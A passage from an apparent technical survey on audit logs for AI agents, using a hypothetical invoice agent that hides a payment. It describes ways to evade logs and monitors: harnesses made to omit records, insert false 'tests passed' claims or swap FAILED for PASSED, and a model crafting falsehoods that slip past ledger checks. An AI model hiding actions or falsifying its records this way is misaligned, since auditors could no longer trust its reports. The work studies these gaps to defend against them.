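If the invoice company runs the recorder on its own server, the suspect has physical access to the hardware. The company can install a device on the memory connection, extract the attestation key and run an altered recorder that passes every remote check. An attested gateway between the agent and its tools would be equally exposed if it ran in the company's building.

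Such attacks require physical access, so the tax office would want to know who holds the machine. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, an organisation such as a cloud provider signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its processors. The tax office compares that identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. A stolen attestation key does not help an attacker pose as the cloud provider, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. The check adds about 5 milliseconds.

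Intel has proposed similar ownership certificates for its own processors, and AMD lets cloud providers use attestation keys that identify the provider. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) instead ties the attestation to a separate physical or virtual security chip certified by the cloud provider. Sakurai reports that this takes 300 to 550 milliseconds and gives attackers another component to target.

All these methods assume that the named organisation does not attack its own machines. Sakurai excludes an attacker with physical access to them. A certificate showing that the invoice company owns the recorder's server would therefore confirm the tax office's worry. If the company rents a server in a data centre that its staff cannot enter, the certificate is useful, but the tax office must trust the data centre's owner not to help the company.

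*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a logging design for groups of agents in which the recording components keep their signing keys in trusted hardware. It still concludes that a recorder that colludes with the suspects cannot be defeated within one organisation's systems. The recorder's false entries can be exposed only where they contradict records that other organisations keep.

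A server must also stay in secure physical custody after it is retired. Suppose auditors rely on a saved attestation report from the day of call 412, and N5's operator later sells the old machine. A buyer who extracts its key might forge a report that appears to date from the same day. To prevent this, the nodes can log the genuine report when they receive it, so that outside checkpoints establish its date.

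For the five-node log, trusted hardware replaces much of the need for honest operators with three other assumptions. The manufacturer must protect its signing keys and certify only genuine chips, the program must be free of exploitable errors, and nobody may tamper with any of the five machines. These assumptions are reasonable if the main threat is an administrator who can log in to N5 but cannot enter the server room. They are much less reasonable if the threat is a company that owns the server and wants to hide 48,000 euros. It then seems safer to keep seven nodes with a quorum of five and use the hardware only as extra protection, so that a broken chip does not by itself fork the log.

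## Why can a log kept by honest nodes still miss actions?

Even if all seven nodes are honest and nobody has tampered with a processor, the nodes can record only what reaches them. If the harness never passes the payment in call 412 to the recorder, they cannot log it. Zhao proves that if the company can leave out a payment without changing anyone else's records, no sound method of checking can establish that all of the agent's payments followed the rules.

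### Complete for which actions?

A claim that a log records "every action" is too vague to test. The invoice agent can order bank transfers, but it may also be able to charge a company card or email a clerk who then makes the transfer. A log with an entry for every transfer is complete for transfers, even if it omits card payments. A completeness claim therefore has to specify a set of actions, the channels through which the agent can take them, and a period.

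For example, the scope might be all transfers that the invoice agent ordered from the company's main bank account in March. If the agent pays 48,000 euros by card instead, the log can omit the payment and still be complete for this scope. A narrow scope is easier to cover, but it gives a dishonest company more ways to make payments outside the log, so the auditor has to ask which payment channels the scope leaves out.

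According to Zhao, the parties must fix the actions and period to be checked, the policy and its version, the records that will settle the claim, who writes each record, and the rule for reaching a verdict before a check begins. In a hypothetical example, a firm states that a person approves every external email. The auditor can check only a much weaker claim, which covers emails with attachments sent in March under version 3 of a policy that lets a person approve a batch at once. Fixing the scope in advance stops the firm from changing it to exclude an email that the auditor has just found.

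Logs of scientific experiments have the same problem. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) proposes that authors submit signed records of the computations behind their papers. An observer program registers each run when it ends, even if the run failed, so an author who makes ten runs with the observer and reports only the best cannot hide the other nine. However, the record does not cover runs made without the observer.

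### Two days with the same log

Suppose the company claims that a person approved every payment above 10,000 euros. Zhao compares two possible histories, which might look like this for the invoice agent.

Consider two possible versions of the same day. In the first, the agent makes 999 calls, and every payment above the limit has an approval. In the second, it makes the same 999 calls and also pays 48,000 euros without approval. The harness leaves out that payment, so the recorder gives the next call the number 412, which the payment would have had. The two logs are byte-for-byte identical, so they have the same root hash, and the honest nodes sign the same checkpoint.

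Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim: supported, contradicted and undecidable. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. The rule can use only the records, so it has to return the same verdict on both days. A sound rule must therefore return "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong on the dishonest day and "contradicted" would be wrong on the honest one.

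In symbols, let R(w) be the records that the auditor reads in history w, and V the verdict. If the claim is true in w₁ and false in w₂, then for any sound rule

$$R(w_1) = R(w_2) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad V(R(w_1)) = V(R(w_2)) = \text{undecidable}$$

The same argument applies to other logs. In any history where the claim is true, adding a payment that breaks the rule would make it false. If the company could always omit that payment from the log without changing the independent records that the auditor reads, the auditor would see the same evidence in both cases, so a sound audit rule could never return "supported".

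Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints do not change the result, because they protect the entries that the company submitted, and those are the same on both days. Adding nodes does not change it either, because seven thousand honest replicas would sign the same 999 entries as seven. Running the recorder in trusted hardware does not help if the harness can make payments without going through the recorder.

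To tell the honest day from the dishonest one, an auditor needs a record that differs between them and that the company does not control. The bank's list of transfers is such a record, because it shows the 48,000 euros only on the dishonest day. Financial auditors already check for missing entries this way, by tracing transactions from outside sources, such as third-party confirmations, into a company's books. An agent's log has no such outside record by default.

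An independent record is necessary but may not be enough. If the company has an account at a second bank, the agent could make the payment from there, and the first bank's list would look the same as on the honest day. Zhao notes that supporting a claim also requires something like a gateway that no action can bypass.

The same applies to approvals. Suppose the log shows an approval for the payment, but only the harness recorded it. The records would look the same if nobody had approved the payment. An independent approval log that omits the amount leaves a similar doubt, because the clerk may have approved a different amount, such as 4,800 euros.

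### One violation can refute the claim

Refuting the company's claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. Suppose the bank's list shows that the agent paid 48,000 euros, and the authorization server's log contains no approval for the payment. If both records are accurate and the server's log is complete, the claim is false, even if other records are missing many entries.

The server's log has to be complete for the whole period when someone could have approved the payment. If an hour is missing, as in Zhao's storage migration case, no one can reach a verdict on this payment, and Zhao would report the missing hour as a separate record-keeping failure.

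The bank's record must also identify who made the payment. If the agent and the clerks share a login, a clerk may have ordered the transfer. Zhao's example has the same problem, because a person could have sent the unlogged fourth email from the shared account.

Zhao's model assumes that independent writers accurately record what passes through them and that the audited party cannot alter their records. It also assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never records one it did not take, and that the account's holder gives any approval sent from a signed-in account. These assumptions can fail in practice. A bank may attribute a transfer to the wrong customer, a thief may use a clerk's account, or a faulty harness may log a payment that never happened.

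The impossibility result holds even if these assumptions fail, because dropping an assumption only adds possible histories, and the auditor still cannot rule out the dishonest day. The refutation does depend on the assumptions, because if the bank's list or the server's log can be wrong, an apparent violation may be an error in the evidence.

### What real harnesses leave out

Zhao's cases are constructed, and no agent ran in them. Dai and colleagues audited sixteen real agent frameworks, looking for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. None had one. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and three kept an append-only log written by the harness itself, one with a checksum.

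This result comes from language models that read the source code and had to cite file and line. Two models from different vendors agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts, and neither found a framework that met the standard. Human annotators rechecked 33 verdicts on other properties and agreed with 26 (79%), just below the researchers' 80% minimum. For this property, people judged the one verdict on which the models disagreed and sided with the stricter model. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

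Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding harness, and made aider falsify that record. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model. In another 14 it added a paragraph stating that it had rerun the tests and that all had passed. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs, because it covers whatever the harness writes.

Records can have gaps even if nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, another coding harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends more than one in a reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. Unmodified SWE-agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 left calls out of its record in 19 of 28 runs. It omitted 37 calls in total, or 9% of those the model sent. The model sent 21 of these in the same reply as other calls, 14 contained an argument that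 SWE-agent rejects, and two remain unexplained.

SWE-agent refused at least 35 of these calls, so they presumably never ran. Its record is incomplete if it is meant to cover everything the model proposed, but may be complete if it is meant to cover only actions that took effect. An investigator would probably want to see the proposals too. If an attacker's hidden instruction made the invoice agent try several forbidden payments before one succeeded, a harness like SWE-agent could record only the successful payment, which would look ordinary.

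Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with an outside log and found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent. The misleading records looked as orderly as the rest.

### Can a careful reader find the gaps?

Dai and colleagues tested whether readers can notice when part of a record is missing or false. They ran five coding harnesses on fourteen short programming tasks, copied 115 records, and removed, rewrote or added one item in each copy. Three language models and twenty human annotators then judged whether the records had been altered, without seeing the original and altered versions side by side.

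| Reader | Altered records judged altered | Unaltered records judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human annotators, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Claude had the fewest false positives but detected only about half of the alterations. Gemini detected more, partly because it flagged records more readily, including many that were unaltered.

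These figures apply to careful alterations, and cruder ones might be easier to detect. The researchers revised their method five times, until a strong language model could not reliably pick out the altered copies even when shown the originals alongside them.

Omissions were especially hard to notice. Dai and colleagues showed two of the models false and honest records from aider and asked directly whether each was faithful. Claude judged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply to be unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek suspected 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 honest ones, so neither model could tell incomplete records from honest ones. Both did better with the invented paragraph, which Claude flagged in all 14 cases and DeepSeek in 11. The paragraph described a test run for which the record showed no output, so a reader had something to question.

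With the harness's record, the models identified the fault in the code in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. But when asked, they overestimated the share of their citations that rested on more than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. An auditor who relied on such a model could get a convincing explanation of call 412 that rested mostly on the company's own account.

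### Comparing the record with an outside ledger

A harness has to contact the model and act on its environment, so Dai and colleagues kept a ledger at these two points, outside the harness. A proxy, a program that relays messages, copied every request to the model and every reply. Another program logged the processes the harness started and the files it changed.

A script then compared this ledger with the harness's record. It classified anything missing from the record as an omission, and anything found only in the record as an invention or a change. The script needed exceptions for text that harnesses legitimately write themselves, such as error messages.

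| Records tested | False or missing items found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| aider, while writing falsely | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Runs used to develop the rules | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| Held-out runs of five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 with all exceptions, 37 with those chosen beforehand |
| Runs of three harnesses with a new model, rules fixed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
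| Runs of the other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The result of 64 out of 66 is the most convincing because the researchers committed to the rules before the records existed. For the 109 out of 115, they added some of the exceptions after reading the records, so the low number of false alarms is less reliable. To check that the rules were not too lenient, they also compared 199 unaltered records with the ledgers of different runs, and the script flagged every one.

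The last column counts only false reports of inventions or changes. The search for omissions also flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records. All 15 came from SWE-agent and were in fact missing calls. The search did not flag four other SWE-agent records with missing calls because they did not meet its preset reporting thresholds.

Giving the language models the ledger as extra input did not make them noticeably better at identifying faults. They were not asked to use it to search for alterations, so the detection results above depend on comparing the two accounts mechanically.

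### How the outside ledger can fail

A dishonest harness could exploit weaknesses in the ledger. Dai and colleagues gave a language model the comparison rules and the ledger's contents, and asked it to add an undetectable falsehood to each of 100 records. The model succeeded in all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the record and failed in all 65 that used new text. The reused sentences passed because the original rules checked only whether the ledger contained a sentence, not how often. A harness might exploit this by copying a genuine approval from one payment to another. A stricter rule stopped all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also produced false alarms on 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

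The comparison also depends on what the harness sends to the model. The harness often doesn't send the last tool result of a run back to the model, so the proxy has no copy of it. One of the two alterations missed in the test with 84 runs was in such a result, where the researchers had changed "FAILED" to "PASSED". If the invoice agent's last call of the day were a payment and the harness didn't send the bank's reply to the model, the harness could change that reply in the log without contradicting the proxy's record.

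A harness can give the model and the auditor the same false information. In 14 further runs, Dai and colleagues had a harness replace the output of any failed test with a passing result before it reached the model or the record. A test failed in 11 of these runs, and each time the proxy's copy contained the false result. The other half of the ledger exposed all 11 replacements because the operating system had reported that the test process ended with an error. That half raised no alarms in 14 control runs.

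All of this relies on three trust assumptions:

- the harness cannot write to the ledger;
- the harness cannot reach the model except through the proxy;
- the operator that runs the ledger is honest.

Dai and colleagues enforced the first two assumptions in the 84 runs by giving the two parts of the ledger separate database accounts and blocking every network connection except the one to the proxy. No connection that tried to bypass the proxy succeeded. They could not enforce honesty in the same way, because whoever owns the database can remove its protections and rewrite the entries.

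The model provider's records offered a partial check on the operator. The provider had stored its own copies of all 708 model calls from these runs, and every copy matched the ledger. The researchers retrieved the copies within a day, whereas a tax office might ask for them years later. In later tests of two other harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls for one and 234 of 316 for the other, though all of these matched.

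For the invoice agent, the assumption that the operator is honest is weak, because the operator is the company under suspicion. If the company deletes call 412 from its log and its ledger, the provider may still have the model's request to pay 48,000 euros, which would show that the log is missing a proposal. Only a party that handled the money, such as the bank, could show that the payment went through.

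The experiments covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes in one research group's sandbox, so they do not show how well the method would work for payments or for agents that run for weeks. The overhead looks manageable, though. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call, and a ledger that does not store repeated copies needs little more space than the record it checks.

### Entries lost under load

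Even if every action reaches the recorder, some entries may disappear when several processes write to the log at once. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a system that checks an agent's commands before they run and appends its decisions and their results to a file. When the actions came one after another, the full versions of the system recorded every step of every action. With several simultaneous writers, many records never reached the file:

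| Simultaneous writers | Records lost in Jing's test | Same share of 1,000 entries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 97 |
| 4 | 21.93% | 219 |
| 8 | 31.32% | 313 |

The test also left 12 malformed lines in the file. The program that read the log skipped such lines without reporting them, so users would not have known anything was missing. Jing recommends a separate check that counts malformed lines.

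A file lock solved the problem by letting only one process write at a time. Each process also had to wait until its record was on disk. No records were lost in five runs each with one, two, four and eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. Jing ran the tests on a single Windows computer, so the loss rates may be quite different on other systems. Jing found this defect and three others by running the system, after design reviews had missed all four.

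The invoice agent averages about one call every 86 seconds, so two entries would rarely collide. Collisions are more likely if the company runs several copies of the agent at the end of the month, or if many processes share one recorder. An attacker who can trigger a burst of harmless calls might also make the entry for a particular payment more likely to disappear.

Any node can detect an accidental loss if the harness numbers each call before the recorder writes it, because losing call 412 leaves a gap between 411 and 413. If the recorder instead numbers entries after reading them back from the file, a lost record leaves no gap, and the nodes accept the remaining entries as a complete sequence.

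## Who can record the actions an operator would leave out?

A gap in a log's numbering reveals an entry lost by accident, but an operator that wants to hide an action, such as a payment, will never give it a number. To find it, an auditor needs a separate record of the same actions, kept by a party outside the operator's control. Designers have tried four approaches. The service that receives a call can sign for it, checkpoints can record whatever passes between the agent and its tools, a tool can refuse to act on anything missing from the log, or every organisation involved can keep its own log and compare it with the others.

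### The bank signs for the payment

In Sello, the receipt system by Figuera, the company cannot forge a receipt because only the called service has the signing key. If the bank took part, call 412 would go as follows:

1. The agent sends the payment order with an authorization token. The token contains the owner's public encryption key and a list of logs, and its issuer has signed both.
2. The bank checks the issuer's signature, then makes the payment or refuses it.
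3. The bank writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the result (success, error or denied), and hashes of the order and of its own reply.
4. The bank encrypts the receipt to the owner's key, signs the encrypted text and submits it to one of the listed logs, which returns an inclusion proof.
5. To find the receipt later, the owner hashes the token and asks each log for entries with that hash. The owner checks the inclusion proof and the bank's signature, then decrypts the receipt.

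The receipt would show that the bank carried out an order at 09:53, but it would contain only a hash of the order, not the amount. The tax office would have to get the order from the company and hash it. The hash of a doctored order for 4,800 euros would not match the one in the receipt. If the company claimed to have lost the order, the office would at least know that one had existed. The bank could record the amount in the receipt itself, using a field that Sello leaves open for the service's own data.

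Figuera assumes that at least one of the services the agent calls is honest during the period in question. That assumption is too weak to ensure that a particular payment is recorded. An honest email provider cannot sign for a transfer it never saw, so the honest service has to be the bank. A receipt from `pay_invoice` would not help if the company runs that tool, because the company could make it sign anything.

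A bank that colludes with the company can sign a false receipt or none at all. Figuera therefore suggests also looking for receipts from other services involved in the same action, as an extra layer of defence rather than a guarantee. The supplier, for example, might sign a receipt confirming that 48,000 euros had arrived.

Figuera considers suppression the most fundamental limitation. If the agent pays from an account at a second bank that issues no receipts, the owner cannot tell that day from one without a payment. Figuera sketches a remedy in which the token names certain services that must publish a signed "heartbeat" at regular intervals, even if the agent has not called them. A missing heartbeat would be evidence of suppression. Nobody has built this, and the operator might be able to block the heartbeats. Heartbeats from the first bank would also not reveal a payment through the second.

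A dishonest company could also evade the search by token if it issued the agent a separate token for call 412 and showed the tax office only the usual one. The office would search for the usual token's hash and find no receipt for the payment, although the bank had signed and published one. To prevent this, the office would need a full list of the agent's tokens from an authorization server that the company does not control.

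The cryptography takes little computing time. On an Apple laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.454 milliseconds and verifying one took 0.281. Creating receipts for the invoice agent's 1,000 daily calls would take less than half a second. These figures come from a simulated log on the same machine, so they exclude the time it takes to reach a real log. Figuera suggests that services submit receipts in the background so that the agent does not have to wait. But if the bank's server crashed between the payment and the submission, the receipt might never reach the log.

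Adoption is a much bigger obstacle. Figuera puts it at zero in 2026 and says services currently have no reason to issue receipts. That could change if a law required them, if payment systems settled only transactions with receipts, or if customers paid more for services that issue them. Figuera also compared Sello with seven other receipt protocols and credited none with a signature by the receiving service. But by Figuera's own description, one of them, Signet, has the called server sign its responses with its own key.

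The lack of adoption matters less for payments, because banks already keep statements. Sello would add the agent's token, which links the transfer to the agent and not just to the company's account. Many other services that an agent might call keep no comparable record for their customers.

### Checkpoints on the agent's path

A checkpoint between an agent and its tools can record the agent's actions without the operator's cooperation. In HANSARD, an architecture by Sardianos and colleagues, recorders capture an agent's activity when it calls the model, calls a tool, sends a message to another agent, writes to memory or delegates a task. Each recorder numbers the entries in its channel, links them in a hash chain and continuously publishes root hashes to a transparency log.

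Suppose the tool-call recorder numbers the payment 412, and somebody deletes the entry before it reaches the log. The gap sets off an alarm as soon as entry 413 arrives. But if the payment was the last tool call of the day, entry 413 doesn't arrive until the next morning, and if the company retires the agent that evening, it never arrives. A signed closing entry every hour, giving the last number used, would limit the wait to an hour.

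Recording several channels also helps, because even if the tool call is missing, the model channel should still contain the model's request to pay 48,000 euros, as in the outside ledger that Dai and colleagues kept.

None of this works if the recorder colludes with the company, because the recorder can give the number 412 to the next call and leave no gap. If the company runs all five recorders, it can also make the other four omit any trace of the payment. Sardianos and colleagues therefore require records from another trust domain (systems another party controls), such as the bank's, to expose a colluding recorder.

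The paper's claim that the sequence numbers provide proofs of completeness holds only for actions that an honest recorder numbered. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) identifies a similar limit in RFC 5848, an internet standard for signing system log messages. The standard helps a reader detect messages that went missing in transit, but it does not specify which steps of an action must produce a message.

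Actions can also bypass all five points. Sardianos and colleagues require the company to sign and publish a "readiness profile" before the agent starts work. The profile lists the channels that have checkpoints and the known channels that don't. If it lists the company card as having no checkpoint, an auditor knows from the start that the log cannot rule out card payments. If the company left the card off the profile, a later card payment would show that the profile was incomplete.

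HANSARD also limits what investigators may conclude from one organisation's records. They may use a sealed trace from a single domain only to describe what the recorders captured. To name a responsible party, they need evidence of causation as well as corroboration from independent recorders in other domains. The company's log alone therefore could not justify blaming the accounts clerk for call 412.

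HANSARD has not been built. Sardianos and colleagues call it an architecture rather than a system, and leave open whether it would be practical for companies to record everything at five points under a normal workload.

### A bank that pays only what the log contains

Receipts and checkpoints record a payment as it happens or afterward. A bank could instead refuse to pay until it has proof that the order is in the log.

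Cheval, Moreira and Ryan (2023), in *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)*, formally verified a protocol of this kind for decryption. Several trustees hold shares of a key. A trustee uses its share only after checking two proofs, one that the log contains the request and one that the log extends the last version the trustee saw. The trustee needs to store only the latest root hash and its own keys to do this.

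Applied to payments, the bank would take the trustee's role. In the toy tree from earlier, suppose the log contains only call 411, so the bank remembers the root 87. The company logs call 412 and sends the bank the order and the new root, 96. The bank hashes the order for 48,000 euros, which gives 65, and joins 87 with 65:

$$10 \times 87 + 3 \times 65 + 1 = 1{,}066 \equiv 96 \pmod{97}$$

The result matches the new root, so the bank pays and stores 96. If the company had logged 4,800 euros but ordered 48,000, the new root would be 45 and the bank would refuse to pay. One calculation checks both conditions in this tiny log, but a longer log needs separate inclusion and consistency proofs.

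The company could still keep one log for the bank and another for the tax office. In the protocol by Cheval and colleagues, anyone can send a trustee a random number, and the trustee signs it together with the root it currently holds. The tax office could ask the bank for this signature and then demand proof that its own copy of the log extends that root. Alternatively, the bank could accept only checkpoints that five of the seven nodes have signed.

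The protocol does not assume that the log's keeper is honest, but it relies on the trustees to refuse requests without valid proofs. Here, the bank must never pay an unlogged order, and the company must have no other bank that would. Cheval and colleagues also advise anyone who cannot access the log, or who receives inconsistent data, to assume that the decryption took place. A tax office that followed this advice would treat a missing log as a reason to suspect a payment, so the company would gain less by withholding the log.

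Logging an action in advance does not show that it succeeded. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a broker that controls what a possibly compromised coding agent may do. The broker writes one entry before an operation and another with the result. If it cannot write the first entry, the operation does not run. When the second write fails, the broker reports an audit failure but cannot undo the operation. The log might then contain the approved order for 48,000 euros but no result, and the auditor would have to ask the bank whether the money had moved.

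### The wait, and what happens when the log halts

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) measured how long an agent has to wait if its actions must be logged before they proceed. Their system holds each new encrypted web connection until a ledger outside the machine has recorded it. Each hold lasted 259 milliseconds on average, mostly spent waiting for the ledger to respond. A typical test task opened 14.6 such connections, so the waits added 3.8 seconds to a task of about a minute and a half. If each of the invoice agent's 1,000 daily calls opened a new connection, the waits would total a little over four minutes a day.

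Airlock keeps the delay this short by making only some actions wait. File accesses, unencrypted web requests and address lookups go ahead immediately, so an intruder who took over the recorder could erase the last few seconds of those records. The records also cover connections rather than individual payments, so if the agent sent two payment orders over one open connection, the ledger might show only that it had contacted the bank.

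Airlock's recorder runs on the same computer as the agent, but trusted hardware isolates the two, which guards against a hijacked agent. If the suspect is the company that owns the computer, the bank has to enforce the wait.

If the bank enforces logging, the company can no longer choose to let its agent carry on when the log halts. For example, if the bank requires five signatures and three of the seven nodes go offline, it can't pay anything. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude denial of service from their guarantees, so their design doesn't specify what to do in such an outage.

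During an outage, the bank could apply the mixed rule described earlier and make only small payments, each after three replicas had signed that they received the order. Large payments would wait, or a person could authorise them by phone and the bank would list those separately. The bank and the tax office should agree on the limit in advance, because the company would benefit from a high one.

### Each organisation keeps its own log

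The bank does not have to block anything if it keeps its own record and somebody compares that record with the company's. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a general method for this. Every node logs the messages it sends and receives, and other nodes review its log. The paper calls these reviewers witnesses, but they do much more than cosign checkpoints.

According to *CFT-Forensics* (2023), the sender in PeerReview attaches a signature to each message, along with a hash that commits the sender to its log. The receiver replies with its own signature and hash, and both store a copy of the message. For call 412, the company would send the bank a signed order, and both would log it. The bank would then forward the signed order to the company's reviewers, who would check that the company's log contains it. The reviewers would also rerun the company's software from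 its last verified state to see whether it sends the same messages.

If the company left call 412 out of its log, the reviewers would have an order signed by the company and a log that omits it. This would be strong evidence, because only the company could have made the signature and the company could not blame the bank for it. If the company refused to show its log, the reviewers would know that it had refused, but they might not learn what the log contained.

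Haeberlen and colleagues guarantee that their system eventually detects a fault and links it to the guilty node, but only if a correct node observes the fault's effects. An honest bank would meet this condition. If the bank colludes and neither side logs the order, the reviewers may have nothing to find.

If the company is dishonest, the reviewers must also include someone honest. *TNIC* (2025), which rebuilds PeerReview on special network hardware, keeps PeerReview's assumption that a node (here, the company) and its reviewers together always include at least one correct party. To allow for two dishonest reviewers, the company needs three, and it should not choose them itself.

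Rerunning the software works well for programs that always give the same output for the same input, but a language model may not do so. The reviewers could treat the model's replies as given and rerun only the harness, which would show whether the harness had changed the amount. Du and Chen face the same problem in Audita, where a rerun on a hosted model gives only statistical support. Their record includes delivery receipts, so a message with a receipt but no entry counts as missing.

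In *Agent Trust Infrastructure* (ATI; Nguyen and Husain, 2026), each organisation keeps its own log of AI agents' actions. Each organisation also certifies its own agents and exchanges only public keys with its partners. When the company's agent contacts the bank's agent, the bank checks the caller's identity and permissions and logs each action it allows. Each entry contains the calling agent's identifier, the model that acted, the time, the tool and a hash of the arguments. The bank would therefore have its own signed entry for call 412, even if the company had none. The log leaves out actions that the bank refused, whereas a Sello receipt can have the result "denied".

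Nguyen and Husain did not test whether separate logs expose an omission, because all eight organisations in their simulation ran in one process and wrote to one shared log. The paper's main result, that the share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84%, comes from the checks that block requests, since the log blocks nothing. The log also has the usual weaknesses of a hash chain without outside checkpoints. Deletions from the end went undetected in a short test, and anyone with the signing key could rewrite the history. Nguyen and Husain suggest outside witnesses or anchoring as remedies.

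*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, also has each participant sign the record of its own agents' actions. The signature commits the participant to its account of an action but does not prove that the action happened. If the company signs an entry for 4,800 euros and the bank signs one for 48,000, the company can no longer claim that it never gave an amount.

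### Comparing the two lists

Let B be the bank's list of payments and L the payments in the company's log. The auditor looks for items that appear more often in one list than in the other:

$$B \setminus L = \text{payments without an entry} \qquad L \setminus B = \text{entries without a payment}$$

Suppose the bank lists payments of 1,200, 3,500, 3,500 and 48,000 euros to one supplier, while the log lists 1,200, 3,500 and 4,800. The second payment of 3,500 and the payment of 48,000 have no matching log entry, and the log entry for 4,800 has no matching payment. An auditor who only checked whether each amount appeared somewhere in the log would not notice that one payment of 3,500 was missing from it.

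*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) uses this two-way test to compare an agent's approved actions with the changes it made. The paper's version matches only the type of operation and its target, so a payment of 48,000 euros would match an entry for 4,800 to the same supplier. For the invoice agent, the test would also have to compare amounts, and the list of payments would have to come from the bank rather than from the agent's own software, where the paper gets both lists.

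The auditor also needs both lists in full. *PCM* (2026) presents a protocol in which agents attach proofs from a log to their messages. These proofs can show that a call happened but not that another call didn't, because the sender chooses which records to disclose. If the company could choose which bank records to pass on, it would leave out call 412, so the tax office should get the list directly from the bank.

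Logs can't be compared years later if their entries have been deleted. Sardianos and colleagues want each organisation to publish its root hashes continuously and disclose the entries only in legal proceedings. The hashes are small enough to keep for years, but the EU AI Act's minimum retention period for logs is only six months, so in year six the tax office might find two root hashes and no entries.

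Even a clear mismatch may not show who acted if the agent shares an account with people. Zhao suggests that an identifier for the program that connected to the gateway could show who sent the unlogged fourth email. The bank should likewise give the invoice agent its own credentials.

The four approaches would respond as follows to different ways of hiding call 412:

| What the company does | Bank signs a receipt | Checkpoint in the company | Bank pays only logged orders | Auditor compares bank and company records |
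|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the payment out of the log | The receipt exposes it, if the auditor has the token | An honest recorder captures it | The bank refuses to pay | The payment has no entry |
| Logs 4,800 euros instead of 48,000 | The hash of the order does not match | An honest recorder captures the true amount | The bank refuses to pay | The amounts differ |
| Pays through a second bank that takes no part | No receipt | An honest recorder captures it, if it passes the checkpoint | The second bank pays | The first bank's list shows nothing |
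| Colludes with the bank | A false receipt, or none | An honest recorder captures it | The bank pays anyway | The bank's list may be false |

The three approaches that rely on the bank all fail if the company uses a second account or the bank is corrupt, so combining them would add little protection in those cases. A checkpoint can still work there, but only if the company cannot corrupt the recorder or pay by another route. The tax office would gain more by comparing the bank's list with the records of a checkpoint run by an outside firm, and by getting a list of all the company's accounts from someone other than the company. If the bank is corrupt as well, the supplier's own books may still show that 48,000 euros arrived.

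## When do supposedly independent operators fail together?

Comparing a bank's records with a company's log exposes a hidden payment only if nobody can falsify both. A quorum has a similar weakness. Requiring five signatures out of seven protects a log entry against two dishonest nodes, but if three nodes share an owner, an administrator, a cloud account or a software version, a single break-in may compromise all three and defeat that protection.

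### How sharing changes the odds

Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance per year of taking over any one of the seven nodes, and no break-in makes another more likely. The chance of losing at least three nodes in the same year is

$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{7} \binom{7}{k}\, 0.02^{k}\, 0.98^{\,7-k} \approx 0.00026$$

The yearly chance is therefore 2.6 in 10,000, or about once in 3,800 years. Suppose instead that one contractor administers N3, N4 and N5, and the attacker has the same 2% chance of taking over the contractor's account. One break-in then gives the attacker three nodes, so the yearly chance rises to 2.0%, about 76 times as high. Over the six years in which the tax office might reopen the accounts, the chance is 11% instead of 0.16%.

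| What the seven nodes share | Yearly chance that an attacker gets three or more |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.026% |
| One administrator for two nodes | 0.20% |
| One administrator for three nodes | 2.0% |
| One program on all seven, with a 0.1% yearly chance that someone exploits a flaw in it | 0.13% |

The 2% and the 0.1% are assumptions, but they show how a small shared risk can outweigh the risk of several separate break-ins. Adding nodes does little about a shared risk. Ten independent nodes tolerate three dishonest ones, and the chance of losing four to separate break-ins in a year is 0.003%, less than an eighth of the figure for seven nodes. But if all ten run the same flawed program, the total risk falls only from 0.13% to 0.10%.

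Some shared failures stop the log without falsifying it. If a cloud provider that hosts three nodes loses power, the remaining four cannot form a quorum, but the outage doesn't let anyone sign a second version of entry 412. But if an intruder copies the signing keys from those three servers, the log can fork.

The members can look for both dangers by listing what each node depends on. For example:

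| Node | Owner | Administrator | Hosting | Log program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | Accounting firm | Own staff | Cloud A | X |
| N2 | Insurer | Own staff | Cloud A | Y |
| N3 | Trade association | Contractor T | Cloud A | X |
| N4 | Law firm | Contractor T | Cloud B | X |
| N5 | Logistics company | Contractor T | Own server room | Y |
| N6 | University | Own staff | Cloud B | X |
| N7 | Credit agency | Own staff | Own server room | Y |

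The nodes have seven different owners, but an attacker could compromise at least three nodes through contractor T, cloud A, program X or program Y.

To prevent this, no administrator, host or program should cover more than f nodes, where f is the number of dishonest nodes the log tolerates. A log with 3f + 1 nodes then needs at least

$$\frac{3f+1}{f} = 3 + \frac{1}{f}$$

different ones of each kind. This is always more than three, so even the largest log needs at least four administrators, four hosts and four programs. Finding four hosts is easy. Four separately written log programs would be expensive, and two programs that disagree about whether an entry is valid could halt the log by themselves.

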